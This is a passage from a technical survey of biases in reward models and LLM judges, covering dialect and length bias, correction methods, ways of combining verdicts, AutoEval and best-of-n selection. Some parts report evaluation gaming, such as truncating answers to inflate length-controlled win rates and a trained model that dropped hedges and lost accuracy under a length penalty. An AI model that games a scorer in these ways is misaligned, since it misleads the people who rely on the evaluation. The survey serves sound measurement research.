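Dialect is another surface feature, and penalizing it affects users as well as rankings. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They converted the prompts and answers of 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, the model gave a higher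 score to a refusal, but after the conversion it gave a higher score to an answer that gave out a PIN.

The scorers also gave the converted answers lower scores than the originals. Some of that difference may be due to awkward text, since speakers had rated the naturalness of one converter's output at only 3.01 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs with human-written text, mostly from Twitter, six scorers favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. Mire and colleagues had to score these texts without a prompt, so this test is imperfect too. The loss of accuracy is better established than a general bias against the dialect. Even so, when the prompt was in African American Language, the scorers tended to favour mainstream replies, which would put a candidate model that answers users in their own dialect at a disadvantage.

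### Plain and correct against polished and wrong

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies both the correctness and the style of answers. It contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers, so a scorer can't succeed by recognising the style of the stronger model. Each answer comes in three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown headings, bold text and lists. In the chat section, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the Markdown version.

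The test compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one, making nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "normal" ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" ones.

In one example, an added phrase changed the score from URM-LLaMa-3-8B more than a factual error did. The scorer gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead, illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

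These are some of the 2024 results:

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM (Qwen) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A scorer that always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones, and BTRM shows a weaker version of this pattern. SOLAR has the best hard accuracy in the table, but it does worse on easy pairs than on hard ones, so it seems to be biased towards plain answers. The difference between easy and hard accuracy is therefore a better sign of style bias than hard accuracy alone.

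Scorers still had difficulty with the hard pairs in September 2026. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports hard accuracies for five scorers, from 44.6% for RM-Mistral to 60.0% for a small version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Four of the five date from 2024, so the best current scorers may do better. The figures also don't match the earlier ones, which put RM-Mistral at 34.9% in 2024. The official scoring code gives the four subjects equal weight, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and some of the discrepancy may arise because *BiasReducer* weighted them differently.

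### Subtracting the length effect

If a scorer's bonus for length is known, the simplest correction is to subtract it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as quality plus a term that depends only on the answer's length in characters, $|y|$:

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(|y|)$$

They estimate the length term from a batch of scored answers, without any human labels. For each length, they average the scores of all the answers of about that length. A refined version fits a line through the nearby points, giving more weight to the closest lengths and less to outliers. Either way the result is a curve, $\hat{r}$, of the typical score at each length. The corrected gap between two answers is

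$$d - \big(\hat{r}(|y_A|) - \hat{r}(|y_B|)\big)$$

Suppose a long answer scores 2.1 and a short one 1.3, a gap of 0.8. If answers as long as the first typically score 1.9 and answers as short as the second typically score 0.8, length accounts for 1.1 points. Subtracting this from the original gap leaves −0.3, so the short answer ranks higher after correction. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

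The correction's main assumption is that long and short answers are equally good on average. If they aren't, the curve of score against length includes real differences in quality, and the correction removes them.

The refined version raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 scorers, with changes ranging from about −1 to 9.2. Huang and colleagues also had eight scorers rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. With one scorer, FsfairX, the refined version raised the correlation with Arena's August 2024 ranking from 0.906 to 0.951, where 1 would be an identical order. The ranking also became harder to game. A measure of how much a model's win rate changes when someone asks it to be brief or detailed fell from 30.0% to 10.1%.

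Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) later re-tested the correction on five scorers in *Reward Bias Substitution* and found a flaw that matters for comparing models. Across all AlpacaEval answers together, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But among answers to the same prompt, the four leading scorers now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five scorers favoured longer answers after the correction.

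The free constant for each prompt probably explains this. If a scorer gives high scores to every answer on prompts that call for long answers, this appears in the curve as a length effect, even though it doesn't affect how two answers to the same prompt compare. Lamparth and Fein aren't neutral judges, because they have a rival method, which removes a "length direction" from the scorer's hidden representation. But the flaw follows from pooling the prompts, and their method reduced the average correlation within AlpacaEval prompts from 0.10 to 0.04.

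### Comparing models at equal length

Dubois and colleagues correct the win rate instead of the individual scores. They fit a formula to the AlpacaEval judge's verdicts on each model $m$ against the baseline $b$, GPT-4 Turbo:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the two models' general strengths. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term allows for prompts that are harder for one model than the other. After fitting, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. This average estimates how often the model would beat the baseline if their answers were equally long.

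GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed. Length control changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral-based model whose answers averaged 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, about level with GPT-4. Across 38 models, the correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement just short of conventional statistical significance. Huang and colleagues applied the same method to learned scorers, and it did about as well as their own method.

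*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate is only sound if each model has written both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model always writes twice as much as the baseline, there are no verdicts on answers of equal length, so the formula has to extrapolate.

Someone can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. Because the formula attributed the losses to length, it raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

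### Editing the scorer itself

BiasReducer covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. It changes only $u$, the row of weights in the scorer's last layer.

An added network first learns to detect each feature in the hidden representation, using pairs that naturally differ in the feature and rewrites that add or remove it. Liu, Miao and colleagues then estimate the direction $C$ in which the representation moves as the feature increases, and take some of that direction out of the weights:

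$$u' = u - \lambda \, \frac{\langle u, C \rangle}{\langle C, C \rangle} \, C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, moving the representation along $C$ no longer changes the score. For each feature, the chosen $\lambda$ is the one that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. Given a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the features by how closely the scores follow them and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the top few edits. This last step needs no human labels.

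The table shows accuracy before and after the edits on RM-Bench's hard pairs and on a set of Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice.

| Scorer | RM-Bench hard, before | After | Arena style conflict, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 60.0% | 66.9% | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 63.9% | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 63.9% | 34.1% | 45.2% |
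| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 54.1% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| RM-Mistral | 44.6% | 55.4% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

These are large gains for a change to one layer, but both tests consist of pairs in which style favors the worse answer, so almost anything that weakens a scorer's response to style will improve its results on them. The average on the Arena pairs is still only 50.8%. Any loss of accuracy would appear on pairs where the better answer is also the more polished one. The limit on lost accuracy restricts that loss for pairs like those used to set the limit, but not necessarily for answers from a new candidate model.

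A training experiment suggests that the edits didn't remove much quality. Training the language model Qwen3-4B with the original RM-Mistral lengthened its answers from an average of 274 words to 331. Training it with the edited scorer produced answers averaging 285 words. Claude Sonnet 5, as a prompted judge, rated the quality of these answers at 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 for those from training with the original scorer. For a Llama model trained the same two ways, the ratings were practically equal.

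### When readers want the longer answer

All these corrections assume that the feature doesn't itself make an answer better, but it often does. A longer answer may include a step the reader was missing, and a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five prompted judges on answers that were either padded or cut short. All five chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time. On the padded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B clearly favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter. A judge can therefore make a distinction between padding and content that a correction based on character counts misses.

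Retraining a scorer to correct a bias can go too far. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* retrained scorers with added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the scorers hadn't previously favoured more often than people did.

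How much people value a feature also varies from test to test. In Soumik's study, two annotators compared Markdown with plain prose on 30 pairs with the same content. They chose Markdown only 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the result differs greatly from the strong human preference for structure in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and no fixed amount of credit for formatting would have suited both groups of readers.

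The objection also affects rankings of models. Huang and colleagues' correction made two of their eight scorers agree less with Arena's ordinary ranking, with BTRM's correlation falling from 0.868 to 0.822. But BTRM's correlation with a length-adjusted version of Arena's ranking rose from 0.843 to 0.868. So whether the correction improved the ranking depends on whether voters' preference for longer answers should count.

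The objection therefore holds for removing a feature's whole effect, but not for removing only the part that exceeds what readers want. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a constant that sets how much of the estimated effect to subtract. Setting it properly requires human judgments on pairs similar to those being scored, so the correction loses some of the convenience of working without labels. It makes sense to report the raw win rate alongside the length-controlled one, because users receive answers at the length the model writes them.

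### Features that aren't on the list

Correcting for length doesn't correct for other surface features. For example, the SimPO model's win rate on AlpacaEval was still inflated after length control. Correcting for a longer list of features still misses any that aren't on the list, and BiasReducer's seven don't include jargon or dialect. CHARM's offset also covers unlisted features, but only for models with Arena ratings.

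Some of these habits may be impossible to list. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, as a rough gauge of that model's style. This measure correlated with the scores from all five scorers. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. They class this among the biases that removing a single direction won't fix.

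Correcting one feature can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2 with a penalty for length. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left both at their original levels. Anyone checking only for length would miss both problems in a candidate model trained this way. Dropping hedges was probably an easy way to shorten answers, since hedges add words and scorers already tend to mark them down.

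Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature. The outcome depends partly on the language model that is later trained against the scorer, and a fixed test set contains no answers from that training. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none included enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

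Correcting for style cannot fix a scorer that measures content poorly. The two short sentences about Schrödinger's cat have the same layout and almost the same length, so a style correction would barely change the gap between their scores, and the correct one scores only 0.01 higher.

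## From verdicts on answers to decisions about models

Scoring two models' answers to 100 prompts produces 100 score gaps. Deciding which model is better requires combining these gaps, and the usual methods can lead to different winners from the same scores.

### Four ways to combine the gaps

A gap is positive when model A's answer scores higher. The *mean score gap* is the average of the gaps. The *mean predicted preference* converts each gap into a forecast and averages the forecasts, as Zhu and colleagues did for the Mismatch Degree. The *share of wins* is the fraction of prompts with a positive gap, whatever its size. The remaining method treats each verdict as a vote and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes, as Arena does with votes from people.

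Suppose A wins 60 of the 100 prompts by 0.5 each and loses the other 40 by 2.0 each.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score gap | (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 2.0) / 100 | −0.5 | B |
| Mean predicted preference | 0.60 × 62% + 0.40 × 12% | 42% for A | B |
| Share of wins | 60 / 100 | 60% for A | A |
| Bradley–Terry rating, fitted to wins | 400 × log₁₀(60 / 40) | A ahead by 70 points | A |

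With only two models, the fitted rating is just the share of wins on another scale. It can also be fitted to forecasts instead of wins, and fitting it to the 42% puts B ahead by 55 points.

The 60% and the 42% can both be right. If the scorer is calibrated, 62% of readers prefer A's answer on 60 of the prompts, and 88% prefer B's on the other 40. A random reader with a random prompt therefore prefers A's answer 42% of the time. Arena's votes measure this rate because each vote comes from one reader. The mean predicted preference is the natural choice for forecasting such votes, but if the scorer's large gaps overstate how strongly people agree, it gives B's 40 big wins too much weight.

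The share of wins requires only that the scorer rank each pair correctly, but it counts a narrow majority of readers the same as unanimous agreement. If 60% of readers prefer A's answer on every prompt, a perfect scorer gives A 100% of the wins.

The mean score gap is the most sensitive to extreme values. A model that wins 99 prompts by 0.1 and loses one by 10 has a mean gap just below zero.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice matters. It used prompted judges to rank 18 language models and compared the rankings with Arena's. When Llama-3.1-70B marked each answer to AlpacaEval's prompts separately, ranking the models by average mark gave a correlation of 0.56 with Arena. Turning the same marks into wins and losses and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings gave 0.88. Most of the judge's marks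 were nearly identical, and the small differences between answers to the same prompt barely showed in the averages. With GPT-4o as the judge and a harder set of prompts, however, averaging did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.94. When the judge compared answers in pairs, the share of wins and the fitted ratings gave nearly the same ranking.

Ranking models by their average score works rather well for learned scorers. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested eight learned scorers and ten language models prompted in four ways each, for 48 judges in all. The judges scored 63 models' answers to 500 difficult prompts. Each judge's ranking was then compared with Arena's using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For seven of the eight learned scorers, ranking by mean score matched Arena better than fitted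 ratings did. The largest difference was for ArmoRM, with a tau of 0.80 for mean scores and 0.76 for fitted ratings. So the size of the gap between two answers' scores seems to carry some information that a count of wins discards, at least for these scorers.

The methods take little computation once the scores exist, so there is not much reason to rely on just one. If they disagree as in the example, someone should read the 40 prompts on which A lost heavily.

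### Random errors and biased errors

Even with perfect verdicts, a win rate depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. For $N$ prompts and a true win rate $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 500 prompts and two evenly matched models, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 points either way. That is enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split, but separating the two leading models in Arena's November ranking would take almost 10,000 prompts, because their seven-point rating gap corresponds to a 51% win rate. Averaging the scorer's forecasts instead of counting wins reduces the noise, since forecasts vary less than results recorded as one or zero. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error over 500 prompts is 0.9 points.

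A scorer's own mistakes do surprisingly little harm if they are random. Suppose it picks the worse answer with probability $e$, whichever model wrote it. The measured win rate is then

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The scorer's errors pull the win rate towards 50% but can't push it past that unless the scorer is wrong more than half the time. If model A's answers are better on 60% of prompts and the scorer errs on 30% of pairs, A's measured win rate is 54%. A still comes out ahead, but it takes about six times as many prompts to be as sure as with an error-free scorer.

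Now take a scorer that makes fewer mistakes but makes them in B's favour. It misses 30% of the cases in which A's answer is better and only 5% of those in which B's is. Its accuracy is 80%, ten points higher than before. Yet A's measured win rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.44$$

The more accurate scorer ranks the models in the wrong order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a highly accurate judge can still get a ranking wrong because of its biases.

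An author term has the same effect. If A and B write equally good answers but the scorer shifts every score gap by an unearned 0.4 in A's favour, A appears to have a 60% win rate. With 500 prompts, someone would reasonably conclude that A is better. With 50,000, the margin of error is ten times smaller, so the wrong conclusion looks more secure. The share of prompts A wins can be even more misleading. If the answers were so similar that all other score differences were smaller than 0.4, A would win every prompt.

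This happens with real verdicts too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges on Arena data. Their raw verdicts gave biased win rates for six models, and the bias could change the models' ranking. Correcting the bias requires human labels on some of the answers.

### Accuracy on pairs, accuracy on models

Tests of scorers usually report how often a scorer picks the right answer from a pair. Whether that figure predicts how well the scorer ranks models depends on which comparisons it gets wrong. The best evidence on this comes from Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that separates Arena votes from checkable answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a range of scorers and prompted judges on the Arena votes, which cover answers from 20 models. For each scorer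 or judge, they calculated the share of individual votes it predicted, leaving out ties, and the correlation between its ranking of the 20 models and the ranking from the votes.

| Scorer | Votes predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Naive Verbosity Model | 59.8% | 0.34 |
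| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Naive Verbosity Model, a baseline that favours longer answers, predicted more votes correctly than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B but ranked the models far worse. Length is a fair guide to a single vote, but scoring by length favours habitually wordy models on nearly every prompt. When the shorter answer won the vote, the baseline was right only 6.1% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was barely better than chance on individual votes, yet its ranking almost matched the voters'. Its many mistakes must have cancelled out because they were spread fairly evenly over the 20 models.

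A scorer that ranks models well isn't necessarily good for labelling training data. Frick and colleagues tested this by having nine scorers each rate 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each scorer's top-rated answer became the preferred one in a training pair. They trained one copy of the Llama model on each scorer's pairs and put the copies on Arena, where people cast 12,190 blind votes comparing the copies and some models without this training. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B reached a rating of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama model. The copy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did not improve on the original, with a rating of 1,173.

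Across the nine scorers, the share of votes predicted was the best guide to the trained model's rating, while the rank correlation had almost no connection with it. RewardBench accuracy was negatively correlated with the rating. Nine scorers are few for estimating correlations, but the contrast makes sense. Frick and colleagues point out that training uses individual pairs, so errors on individual pairs matter. More simply, all 16 answers to a prompt came from the same model, so a scorer's fairness between models didn't help.

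### Exaggeration and favouritism in JuStRank

JuStRank looks more closely at errors in judges' win rates. Several of its learned scorers did well overall. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B had a tau of 0.82 with Arena's ranking, so it put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as Arena. That is about the same as the best prompted judge, which has nine times as many parameters. The weakest learned scorer, Eurus-RM-7B, had a tau of about 0.64. JuStRank also ranked the judges differently from RewardBench, as one would expect from the Preference Proxy results.

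Gera and colleagues then compared win rates for 968 pairs of models according to each judge and according to Arena's voters. Many judges exaggerated. When voters preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often put the figure above 90%. Gera and colleagues call this *decisiveness* and measure it by fitting a curve from the human win rate to the judge's. The curve has a single parameter, $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the two win rates agree. At $\alpha = 2$, the curve is

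$$F(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which turns a human win rate of 60% into 65% and one of 80% into 90%. All eight learned scorers had values above 1, from 1.39 to 2.49.

Some exaggeration is unavoidable because Gera and colleagues counted wins. Readers differ, so even the better answer loses some human votes, while a scorer gives the same verdict every time. Gera and colleagues mention two possible causes: this disagreement among voters, and shortcuts that judges may use to recognise answers from strong models. They could not tell how much each contributes, though the differences between judges suggest that the voters aren't the whole explanation.

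Exaggerating the difference between models doesn't change their order, and it can help, since a wider difference takes fewer prompts to detect. But the scorer's win rate may then be a poor estimate of how many people would prefer a model. A company that sees a 90% win rate may find that fewer than nine in ten of its customers are happier with the new model.

The second measure, *system bias*, captures favouritism. For model $a$, it is the average difference between the judge's win rates and the human ones, after allowing for the judge's general tendency to exaggerate:

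$$B_a = \text{average over opponents } b \text{ of } \big(\hat{P}_{ab} - F(P_{ab})\big)$$

Here $\hat{P}_{ab}$ and $P_{ab}$ are the win rates of $a$ against $b$ according to the judge and the voters, and $F$ is the curve fitted to that judge. Without the curve, a judge whose win rates are more extreme than the voters' would appear biased toward every strong model and against every weak one.

Gera and colleagues summarise a judge's favouritism as the standard deviation of $B_a$ over all the models. For the learned scorers it ranged from 7.6 to 13.8 percentage points, well above the 4.4-point margin that comes from using 500 prompts. So for many pairs of models in this test, favouritism was probably a bigger source of error than the limited number of prompts. Across all 48 judges, those with more system bias tended to rank models less well (a correlation of −0.56), and the more decisive ones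 tended to rank them better (0.55).

Most of the judges favoured the same model, Athene-70B, and many put it first. Most also ranked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lower than humans did. Its median place among the judges was 38th, compared with 27th in the human ranking. This repeats the problem seen with the overvalued SimPO model, but with many more judges.

The voters and the judges, however, saw different prompts. Arena had not released the prompts behind its votes, so Gera and colleagues used 500 prompts designed to resemble them. A model that is better at these 500 than at the voters' prompts would appear to benefit from bias.

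### High correlations and close models

A high correlation with Arena's ranking is often less impressive than it sounds, because a list that includes both weak and strong models is easy to put roughly in order. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of 40 models puts all 20 of those pairs in the wrong order, but the new list still has a Spearman rank correlation of 0.996 with the original.

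Most practical decisions are between models of similar quality, such as a new version of a model and the previous one. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated their results using only pairs of models with similar ratings, leaving out any pair whose margins of error on Arena overlapped. Agreement with Arena fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval answers, Kendall's tau dropped by about 0.25 for pairs rated around 40 points apart, a gap at which the stronger model should win about 56% of the time.

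With a fixed number of verdicts, using more prompts gave better rankings than making more comparisons on each prompt. This is probably because comparisons on the same prompt share its peculiarities, so the tenth comparison on one prompt adds less information than the first comparison on another.

Close pairs are not always a problem for the overall ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2026 study of text ranking in which judges disagreed mostly about pairs with small differences in quality, so their disagreements had a limited effect on the final order. Two models that are hard to tell apart may also be nearly interchangeable for the user. Close pairs become a problem when someone needs to know whether a small change improved a model.

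### AutoEval

The most ambitious use of a learned scorer to rank models is Arena's AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional rating before people have voted on it. Arena trains the scorer on millions of votes and reports that it predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Arena rates a new model in four steps. It first samples prompts and pairs of answers from its live battles. It then has the new model answer the same prompts, and replaces one answer in each pair with the new one. The scorer rates both answers, and Arena converts the gap between their scores into a fractional vote, so that a gap of 0.8 counts as 0.69 of a vote for the higher-scoring model and 0.31 for the other. Finally, Arena adds these fractional votes to the human votes on all the other models and fits the ratings as usual.

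AutoEval therefore uses the mean predicted preference in a Bradley–Terry fit. This suits its aim of predicting how people will vote, and the fractional votes avoid the exaggeration that comes from counting wins. The human votes also hold the other models' ratings in place, so only the new model's rating depends mainly on the scorer.

Any bias towards the new model affects that rating in full. An unearned 0.2 in every gap would raise it by up to 35 points on Arena's scale. In the ranking of 22 November, 35 points would have brought the model in fifteenth place level with the leader.

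To check the method, Arena trained a scorer on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate the models released after that date. The correlation between the AutoEval ranking and the later ranking from live votes was above 0.98, and most of the AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' margins of error. Arena also reports how often AutoEval picked the better of two models, using more than 40 test models:

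| Difference in live rating | Expected win rate of the better model | AutoEval picks the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | Under 50.7% | Live votes can't separate the models |
| Over 10 points | Over 51.4% | More than 90% of the time |
| Over 15 points | Over 52.2% | Always |

The results by size of difference are much more informative than the correlation because they concern close models, and they are remarkably good. To rank every pair more than 15 points apart correctly, the scorer's unearned preferences must differ by less than about 0.09 between any two models that close, which is far less than the favouritism in JuStRank.

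Arena might do so much better because its scorer learns from the same population of voters it has to predict, on the kind of prompts they write, and from recent votes on recent models. Arena says keeping this up requires continual work, because users' expectations change and the differences between models get subtler. Someone who runs a downloaded public scorer on prompts about tax law has none of these advantages and has little reason to expect the same accuracy.

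Arena is also reporting on its own product and has an interest in it looking reliable. Its conclusion is fairly modest, though. It suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full test with voters, and it labels the scores and updates them once enough votes arrive. Arena's test of AutoEval measures only agreement with votes, so it can't reveal a weakness that the scorer shares with the voters.

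### Picking one answer from several models

When a scorer chooses which of several models' answers a user sees, each mistake gives the user a worse answer, and averaging over prompts can't cancel it. Suppose model A's answer is better than model B's on 60% of prompts. If a scorer picks between the two answers on each prompt and is right 56.6% of the time, as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was on Arena votes, the user gets the better answer less often than by always using A. The same scorer could still correctly identify A as the better model over many prompts.

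The opposite can also happen. The biased scorer that ranked A and B in the wrong order was 80% accurate, so it would be good for picking answers but bad for ranking the two models.

Taking the highest of many scores also often selects an answer that the scorer has overrated. If ten answers are equally good and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score is about 1.5 points too high on average. This does little harm if the answers all come from one model and the errors are random, since the ten answers are equally good. But when several models are compared, taking the highest score favours any model whose style the scorer overrates, and drawing more answers makes this worse.

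Suppose two models are equally good and their scores each have a standard deviation of 1, but the scorer adds one point to every answer from model A. With one answer from each model, A's scores higher 76% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the top score comes from A about 95% of the time, because the highest scores in a large sample lie close together and one extra point is nearly always enough to put A ahead.

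### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how much a common accuracy measure can overstate a judge's usefulness for picking answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores, which are themselves only a stand-in for quality. The correlation over all the answers was 0.47, which many developers would accept.

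To measure what this was worth, Landesberg calculated the *recovery*:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of perfect picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

The judge closed only 21% of the gap between random and perfect picks. If random picks averaged 70 out of 100 and perfect picks averaged 80, the judge's picks would average about 72. GPT-5 chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

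This is because some prompts get better answers than others. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's marks, and four fifths of the variation in the reference scores, was between prompts. A judge that recognises which prompts have good answers gets a respectable correlation, but that doesn't help it choose among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was just 0.27. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain would require a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42.

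Easy cases can hide the weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, but the judge got no better at telling the four serious answers apart.

Landesberg suggests that an overall correlation can still be suitable for ranking whole models. That seems too generous when the models answer the same prompts, because a judge that gave every answer to a prompt the same mark could have a high overall correlation but could not rank the models at all. Ranking models differs from choosing single answers because a weak signal within each prompt adds up over thousands of prompts, while a user sees the result of only one choice at a time.

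Part of GPT-5's trouble was that it marked too coarsely, using only about 20 different marks and tying two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut the ties from 60% to 4% and raised the recovery from 21% to 61%, though some very easy pairs inflated these figures. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than marking each answer once.

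A learned scorer rarely produces ties, and its training compares answers to the same prompt, so it may well do better than a judge that gives round-number scores. But it needs the same evidence as the judge, which is how good its picks are among answers of similar quality. Three of Landesberg's four answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so bias towards particular models could have done little to worsen the results.

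### RoBoN's two safeguards

RoBoN, the method that draws answers from a pool of models one at a time, has to deal with the scorer favouring some models over others. Its pool has four small models, of which one specialises in mathematics, two specialise in programming, and one is general-purpose. The scorer is an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

The first safeguard replaces each score with a percentile. Geuter and Kornhardt collected a large set of scored answers from each model and ranked every score against those from the same model. An answer at 0.9 scores higher than 90% of its model's usual answers. An undeserved bonus shared equally by all of a model's answers doesn't affect these ranks. Without this step, RoBoN did no better than the average of the four models used separately.

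Percentiles also remove real differences in quality between models. If one model is consistently better, its median answer still gets 0.5, the same as a weaker model's median answer. This did little harm in the experiment because the four models did almost equally well on average, which is surprising for such different specialists. In a pool with one clearly superior model, ranking each answer only against others from the same model would often fail to select the superior model's answers.

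The second safeguard is a count of how many answers agree. RoBoN builds up a set of answers. At each step it considers the next answer from every model, adds the one that most improves the set, and draws a new answer only from the model that wrote it. With the settings in the experiment, the value of a set is essentially

$$0.4 \times r_{\text{top}} + 0.6 \times a_{\text{top}}$$

where $r_{\text{top}}$ is the highest percentile in the set and $a_{\text{top}}$ is the share of the set that gives the same final result as that top answer. At the end, RoBoN returns the top answer.

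Suppose the set has four answers to a mathematics problem. The top answer scores 0.95, and three of the four, including the top one, give the result 12. One model then produces an answer that scores 0.99 with the result 7, and another produces one that scores 0.60 with the result 12. Adding the first would give the set a value of 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 1/5, or 0.52. Adding the second would give it a value of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 4/5, or 0.86, so RoBoN adds the second. Plain best-of-n would have returned 7 because that answer has the highest score, even though no other answer has the same result.

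Geuter and Kornhardt tested the method on five sets of problems, mostly in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy by the number of answers drawn for each problem.

| Method | 16 answers | 64 answers | 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one model, averaged over the four | 54.8% | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Best-of-n with an equal share from each model | 53.2% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| RoBoN | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.1% |

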